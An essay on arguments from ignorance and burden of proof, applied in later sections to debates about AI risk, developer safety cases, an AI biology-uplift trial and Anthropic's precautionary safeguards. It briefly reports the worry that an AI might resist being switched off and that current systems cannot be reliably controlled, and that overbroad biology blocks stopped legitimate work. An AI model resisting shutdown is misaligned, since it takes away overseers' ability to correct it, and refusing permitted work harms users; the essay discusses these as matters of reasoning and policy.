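Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows when Rumsfeld's motto that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false. If finding something would have made a claim more probable, looking for it and not finding it must make the claim less probable, at least slightly. So someone who would have counted an incriminating letter as evidence that Bob is a spy can't also count the lack of one as evidence that he is a brilliant spy. Stephens adds that the search must be real and that we have to consider everything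 else we know. Finding no bear tracks around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend staying there likes to cover them up. A claim can also remain probable after its probability falls, as when a poor inspection finds no asbestos in a building that probably contains it.

People seem to be sensitive to some of these differences. When Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate how convincing various arguments were from 0 to 10, arguments from negative evidence scored only slightly lower than positive ones (4.27 against 4.53). The reliability of the source mattered much more (5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones). In a second experiment, 72 students found it fairly convincing that a book was on the library shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent (6.16), but less convincing that a book was absent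 because the catalogue did not list it as present (4.0). This is a problem for the view that the fallacy lies in arguing from "not disproved" to "exists". Such an argument can be good if the catalogue reliably marks missing books.

Hahn and colleagues dismiss "shifting the burden of proof" as a catchphrase for weak arguments from ignorance. They are right that naming a misplaced burden does not explain why a conclusion lacks support, but their calculation does not cover cases where someone unfairly demands proof without drawing a conclusion.

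### The gun that may be loaded

Walton also counts a very different case as a good argument from ignorance. Larry picks up a gun and doesn't know whether it is loaded. He presumes that it is, or may be, and handles it accordingly. This is sensible, but it is less clear that he has inferred anything about the gun.

The closure premise doesn't help Larry. If the gun were unloaded, he wouldn't know that just by picking it up, so his not knowing is no evidence that it is loaded. Hinton concludes that Larry is being prudent rather than drawing an inference from missing evidence. Walton had written elsewhere that someone in this position infers that the gun is loaded. Hinton replies that they infer only that it *might* be, and act as though it were. He says he would not point a gun at anyone even if he remembered taking the bullets out. He allows that Walton's view is consistent if the aim of such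 reasoning is always to choose an action rather than form a belief. But Walton applies the same scheme to questions such as what Aristotle wrote about, where there is no action to choose.

Jean Wagemans makes a related criticism in *Conceptualizing Fallacies*. He finds that Walton judges arguments from ignorance by two tests, whether we would have found evidence if it existed and how bad the consequences of a mistake would be, but has no general rule for when to use which. It is also unclear which consequences count. In judging Senator McCarthy's accusations, Walton considers the harm to the people accused but not the harm that real Communists might have done, which McCarthy's supporters would have stressed.

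A simple decision rule separates the two tests. If a precaution would prevent a harm entirely, it is worth taking when the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity is greater than the burden of the precaution. Suppose Larry puts the severity of shooting someone at 10 million units and the burden of pointing the gun elsewhere at 1. He should point it elsewhere if there is more than a one in ten million chance of its going off and hitting someone. Clearing everyone out of the building might be a burden of 20,000 units, and would be worthwhile only if the chance were above one in 500. If he thinks the chance is one in a thousand, he should point the gun away but leave people where they are. Both decisions rest on the same belief, that an accident is very unlikely.

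Treating the gun as loaded is a precaution: Larry acts as if it were loaded, without believing that it is, because the harm from being wrong would be too great. What he should assume depends on what he is about to do. A guard who may need the same gun to defend herself should assume that it is empty, and check. Both precautions are sensible, although they would contradict each other as conclusions about the gun. The rule does not answer Wagemans's question about whose losses count, but people who use it have to state which losses they are counting. Applying it also requires a probability, so evidence still matters. If Larry opens the gun and sees that the chamber is empty, he has less reason for the precaution.

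*Presumptive Reasoning And The Pragmatics Of Assent* (1998) challenges such a sharp division between evidence and prudence. In a statistical test, researchers assume that a drug has no effect unless the data are surprising enough, and textbooks tell them to choose the threshold by weighing how serious each of the two possible errors would be. If a test has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there and a 60% chance of missing one that is, whoever designed it has in effect treated the first error as 12 times as serious. The paper concludes that science, too, is about deciding what to accept. That is a fair description of how researchers set thresholds, but the seriousness of an error only determines how much evidence they ask for. It can be a good reason to run another trial, but it doesn't make the drug any more or less likely to work.

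### The presumption of innocence

Criminal courts acquit people whose guilt the prosecution has not proved. Walton treats this as another good argument from ignorance, made reasonable by the burden of proof. The closure premise can't justify it, because the acquittal stands even if the accused is guilty and the court doesn't know it, as may well happen when a burglar wears gloves or a witness forgets.

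The recent paper *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* concludes from such cases that if some arguments from ignorance are good although the closure premise need not hold, closure can't explain every good one. Precautions like Larry's seem to support the same conclusion.

Tuzet answers, quoting the philosopher Richard Robinson, that an acquittal is "a decision to treat the accused henceforth as innocent" rather than a conclusion about what happened. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst similarly deny that an acquittal is an argument from ignorance, since the court finds only that nobody has proved guilt. Suppose a court considers it ten times as bad to convict an innocent person as to acquit a guilty one. It should then convict only if the probability of guilt is above ten elevenths, or about 91%. It would acquit someone who is 70% likely to be guilty, and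 it would be a mistake to infer from the acquittal that they probably didn't do it.

The recent paper is right if "argument from ignorance" covers every argument in which a lack of proof is a reason for something. The cases it relies on show that a lack of proof can be a reason to act in a certain way, if a rule or a comparison of the downsides connects the two. But they do not show that anyone can conclude that a claim is *false* without closure, or something close to it.

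The law sometimes uses both kinds of reason at once. In American discrimination cases, a qualified applicant who lost a job to someone of another race can win if the employer offers no explanation. Tuzet reports Judge Richard Posner's reasoning that an employer with an innocent explanation could easily have produced some evidence of it. The employer's silence is therefore evidence of discrimination, as well as a failure to meet a legal requirement.

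However, not every presumption rests on a lack of proof. In *Presumptions, and How They Relate to Arguments from Ignorance*, Bodlović (2019) describes two tourists who ask a local for directions. They presume that her answer is right, and either of them would need a reason to doubt it. But they presume this because she told them the way, not merely because nobody has contradicted her. He thinks the close link Walton draws between presumptions and arguments from ignorance holds, at best, for practical presumptions, which people adopt because they have to decide something before the evidence settles it.

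### Questions to ask

In 2010 the chief medical officer of health in Ontario, Canada, reported that there was no scientific evidence that low-frequency sound from wind turbines harms people's health. Someone deciding what to make of such a statement could ask:

- What is supposed to follow from it? It might be that the sound is harmless, that it is probably harmless, or that the province can go on building turbines.
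- Did anyone look, and for what? A study of hearing loss would not reveal disturbed sleep.
- If the sound were harmful, how likely is it that these studies would have found the harm? A short study of a few households could easily miss a small or slow effect.
- What else do we know? It matters how loud the sound is inside people's homes, whether there is a plausible way for it to cause illness, and whether anyone had a reason to keep unwelcome results quiet.
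- If the conclusion is about what to do, what would each mistake cost, and who would bear it? Neighbours might lose their health if the turbines are harmful, and everyone who uses electricity might pay for restrictions if they aren't.
- Does a rule settle what happens in the meantime? Planning law might require the developer to show that the turbines are safe or the objectors to show that they are not. Whichever side loses for lack of proof may still be right about the sound.

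## Who must prove what in arguments about AI risk

People who argue about the dangers of AI often say that the burden of proof lies with the other side. Whether they are right depends on which of three claims is in dispute:

- Advanced AI will be catastrophic.
- Advanced AI will be safe.
- Governments should (or should not) let developers proceed.

Anyone who asserts either of the first two claims has to support it, while someone who only doubts them has nothing to prove. Many views also fall between the two. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe accepts neither claim, but would have to give reasons for the 5% if asked.

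The third claim is about what to do, so it depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how likely a catastrophe is. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 1% can disagree about pausing AI development if one thinks a delay would do little harm and the other expects AI to speed up cures for common diseases.

### Unicorns and extraordinary claims

In an online discussion about an AI pause, the writer of the opening post objected to the phrase "the burden of proof is on X" because it implies that one side has nothing to do. The writer wanted people to say instead how likely they thought a claim was to begin with, and why. A commenter defended the phrase, arguing that someone who claims to have seen a unicorn ride past should have to prove it, since as far as we know there are no unicorns. Another comment applied this to AI. The commenter argued that no AI system has yet tried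 to kill everyone, which they compared to the absence of unicorns on film, and that nobody is sure how powerful the systems of the next 10 to 20 years will be, so someone should have to show that they will be both powerful and lethal.

This correctly places the burden of proof for the first claim, and asking for support does not shift it. The comparison with unicorns is weaker. The closure premise is plausible for unicorns, since somebody would probably have filmed one by now, but it fails for AI systems that nobody has built, because they could not have left a record however dangerous they would be. The good behaviour of existing systems is some evidence about similar ones, but weaker evidence about much more capable ones. The commenter concluded only that lethal AI was unlikely, whereas concluding that future AI will be safe would have been an argument from ignorance.

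The same commenter caricatured the other side as saying "I don't have to prove anything" because a clever enough AI would find a way. Some people come close to saying this. In another discussion, a commenter said that a debater who says we are completely safe has a burden of proof, while one who says that building a more intelligent species "doesn't seem very safe" has none. That is correct if the second debater only doubts that building such a species is safe, but if they mean that it is dangerous, they are evading a burden of proof.

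The forum post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues that AI ruin is the ordinary claim and safety the extraordinary one. Its argument rests on five "axioms": AI only gets better, more intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI (make it pursue what people value), resources are finite, and nobody can stop an AI more intelligent than we are.

The writer gives reasons, so the argument doesn't shift the burden of proof. But "nobody knows how to align AI" implies "AI will be unaligned" only if we also assume that AI will turn out badly unless somebody knows how to prevent it. Without that premise, the step is an argument from ignorance. People can get good results from things they don't understand, as they did when they relieved pain with aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

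Calling the conclusion "ordinary" does not supply what the argument is missing. As one commenter replied, everybody thinks their own conclusion follows naturally from the evidence, so by this test nobody would ever think their own claim extraordinary. Another pointed out that companies can only sell AI that does more or less what its users want, so existing products must be aligned well enough to sell. The commenter expected others to answer that this level of alignment would not be enough for a superintelligent system, and objected that this answer assumes such a system would appear suddenly rather than through gradual improvement.

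### Does uncertainty make AI safe?

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He called existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction) "a distant possibility, just like every other future" one might imagine, and concluded that we should "take the plunge". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) summarised this as the argument that we have no idea what will happen, therefore it'll be fine.

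Alexander considers three premises that might connect the two. One is that hardly anything ever threatens to kill everyone, so we should start from a very low probability that AI will. He answers that the starting probability depends on what we compare AI with. None of the previous hundred or so major inventions killed humanity, but he says that more intelligent successors to existing species have wiped out their predecessors every time.

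Another possible premise is that extinction is only one of many outcomes and so gets only a small share of the probability. But anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing more alternatives to it. If a 100-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, we could think of dozens of harmless reasons for its visit without becoming any safer. (*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* contains the opposite mistake, when its writer argues that "the space of AI ruin is vast". The number of ways something could happen doesn't tell us how likely it is.)

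The last premise is that we must treat the chance of an unproved danger as zero. This is the argument from ignorance. Alexander compares it to doctors' statements that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's criticism is valid against anyone who concludes that AI is safe. But "it'll be fine" is his phrase, and Cowen's stated conclusion was about what to do. A person can consistently say that nobody knows what will happen and that we should go ahead anyway, for instance because earlier gambles on new technology have turned out well. Cowen says something like this about fire. His mistake is to call extinction a "distant" possibility, which sounds like a low probability, after arguing that nobody can foresee such things. Alexander can therefore fairly ask him for a probability and the reasons for it.

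Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is also doubtful. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But someone who knows nothing about an object can't give a 50% chance to each of red, blue and green, which is much the same problem he finds in counting outcomes. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and he should give doubters reasons for that figure, just as Cowen should for his.

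### How much do worried people have to show?

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that, given the stakes, we should want "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He first gives reasons for concern, so he isn't shifting the burden of proof. He argues, for example, that nobody has a satisfactory method for controlling even current systems, and that an AI with a goal of preserving itself might resist being switched off.

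Someone who sets a high standard of proof because of the harm that being wrong could do is making a precautionary assumption. A person who thinks the danger is very unlikely needs only ordinary evidence to say so, and can then argue separately about which precautions are worthwhile.

Some critics compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite possible loss justifies acting on any probability that God exists, however small. Bengio replies that the probability here is not tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, though he accepts that polls alone should not determine policy. He also acknowledges that caution has drawbacks, such as finding a cure for cancer a little later. He therefore offers both a probability and a comparison of possible losses, as the third claim requires, although a critic can dispute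 either.

A more recent exchange between philosophers is about how much proof a more modest claim needs. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, estimate the risk by considering the main ways humanity might survive powerful AI. Progress might stall, governments might ban further development, we might succeed in aligning AI, or we might reliably detect and disable systems that go wrong. Rory Svarc objects to their doubts about alignment. He says that AIs whose goals conflict with ours need not destroy us, just as rival states don't always destroy each other. They answer that they set out only to give reasons for thinking success less likely, not to prove that alignment will fail. This neither shifts nor evades a burden of proof, because they defend the claim they made. It also means that nobody can cite their argument as proof that alignment will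 fail.

Leonard Dung's objection is harder to answer. If the list leaves out some ways to survive, adding up the ones on it will overstate the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might stay away. This is an argument from missing evidence, which assumes that if there were another likely way to survive, we would have thought of it. That assumption is reasonable for parties, because we know why people miss them, but nobody has experience of living with superintelligent AI. Cappelen and colleagues also agree to add Dung's suggestion that well-behaved AIs might restrain the others, so their first list was incomplete.

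### Should developers have to prove that AI is safe?

Akash (2023), in *Reframing the burden of proof*, complained that some people expect independent testers to find evidence that a model is dangerous, and assume the model is safe if the testers find none. That is an argument from ignorance unless the tests would have revealed any danger. Akash proposed that developers should have to give a government body evidence that their models are safe, much as drug companies do, and suggested "beyond a reasonable doubt" as the standard.

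A reader replied that the rule's obvious meaning was a ban on all AI development, because nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. The reader expected that officials who enforced it less literally would demand something like a six-thousand-page document that only large companies could produce, or proof of something narrow, such as that a model would never output a racial slur.

Neither of them commits a fallacy. The proposal is a rule about who must show what before a release, and it no more implies that AI is dangerous than the presumption of innocence implies that a defendant is innocent. The reply shows that the standard of proof matters at least as much as who bears the burden, but not that AI is safe. Nor does it refute the proposal, since someone who thinks the danger is great enough could accept a ban. Akash acknowledged that nobody yet had a concrete standard, and suggested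 that one possibility was requiring developers to understand a model's inner workings well enough to explain its outputs.

Another reader preferred the term "burden of evidence", expecting that developers would in practice report how hard they had looked for problems and that they had found none. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. The post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares testing an AI with testing a bar, which engineers pass or fail for a particular use by measuring how it performs at a given temperature and load. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, covers many known kinds of failure, but there is no agreed standard that a model must meet, so passing doesn't show that it is safe for any particular use.

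*Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that in high-risk industries with mature risk management, the burden of proof falls on the developer or manufacturer. Supporters of applying this rule to AI add that developers are best able to test their own systems. Opponents reply that most product regulations followed decades of experience and visible harm, and that an overcautious drug regulator keeps good medicines from patients. These are reasonable arguments about the third claim because they concern the consequences of a rule.

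*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, combines two demands. It holds that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed. This is the ordinary burden of proof, applied to what a company says about its product. But it also quotes three advocacy groups that want companies to prove their products are not harmful. A company that has never said its product is harmless has no such burden in an ordinary argument, so a legislature or regulator would have to impose it.

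### A trial that found no significant difference

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks without human guidance. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

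The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps beginners make viruses. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

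The formula for failed searches shows how little we learn from the headline result. Suppose someone initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference, and the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm. Learning only that the trial found no significant difference should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If they had considered a tripling instead of a doubling, its probability would fall to about 22%.

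Some of the other results favoured AI. The group with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance) and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers added an analysis of all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large benefit, but weak evidence against a modest one.

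The trial is much weaker evidence about later models, though its limits aren't evidence that those models do help beginners. The closure premise would have to be that the trial would have detected such help, but it couldn't have, because those models did not exist. People may also get better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of those who had it never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

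### Precautions without a finding of danger

In May 2025, the month before the trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections, including filters against requests for help with biological weapons and measures to prevent theft of the model. It had designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company was adding them as a precaution because it "could not rule out the need" for them. The paper does not claim that Opus 4 could provide such help.

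Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, much as someone treats a gun as loaded without believing that it is. Concluding that the model was dangerous because the danger couldn't be ruled out would have been an argument from ignorance. Anthropic also had some evidence, since Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on relevant tests, and some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic's announcement said that its policy required stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The policy thus put the burden of proof on the claim that a model did *not* need them. The company added that it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary.

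The trial included models from the Opus 4 series. It found no significant difference, but that doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake. Anthropic had to decide before the results existed, and the results don't rule out a substantial effect.

Precautions can still be too broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on a later model by about 85% because they were stopping legitimate work, but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology. This could be sensible even if Anthropic thought the model just as dangerous as before, because under the decision rule for precautions, greater disruption to legitimate work is itself a reason to do less.

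### A threshold not crossed

Anthropic has since used a higher threshold, CB-2, for models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos is the same model as the generally available Fable but without Fable's strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access to it.

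Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the release. Teams, including experts on viruses that infect bacteria, used Mythos for research exercises and wrote reports. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how original an idea was or cited barely relevant research. However, graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released two months earlier.

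Anthropic's reasoning is better than "we found no evidence of danger" because the testers observed failures that they would not expect of a model able to replace scarce experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes weaknesses of this kind as "disqualifying" for CB-2. But the inference assumes that the failures were caused by the model rather than the test. The Mythos teams also reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model. With better tools or more practice, the same model might have done better.

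Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance" when some later model makes a sudden leap. He also asks what score would have counted as crossing it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how likely a dangerous model would be to fail the test, and they need to know that before treating a pass as reassuring. He doesn't have to show that Mythos is dangerous to raise this doubt. But his prediction that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses goes further and needs its own support.

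Anthropic treated uncertainty differently in the two decisions. In 2025, it added protections because it wasn't sure that Opus 4 was below a threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this much less clear than for previous models, and in September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the thresholds concern different weapons and the company already had safeguards in place. But applying the 2025 reasoning to CB-2 would favour acting before anyone was sure that a model had crossed it.

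Kate Vredenburgh, another critic to whom Cappelen and colleagues reply, discusses a precautionary principle that forbids policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. If the danger builds up through small improvements, no single new model may raise the risk enough to trigger the principle. One proposed remedy is for companies to set intermediate warning levels before testing and commit to adding protections at each one. A company that reached a warning level would then have to justify *not* adding protections, even if it had no proof that the model could help create a novel weapon.
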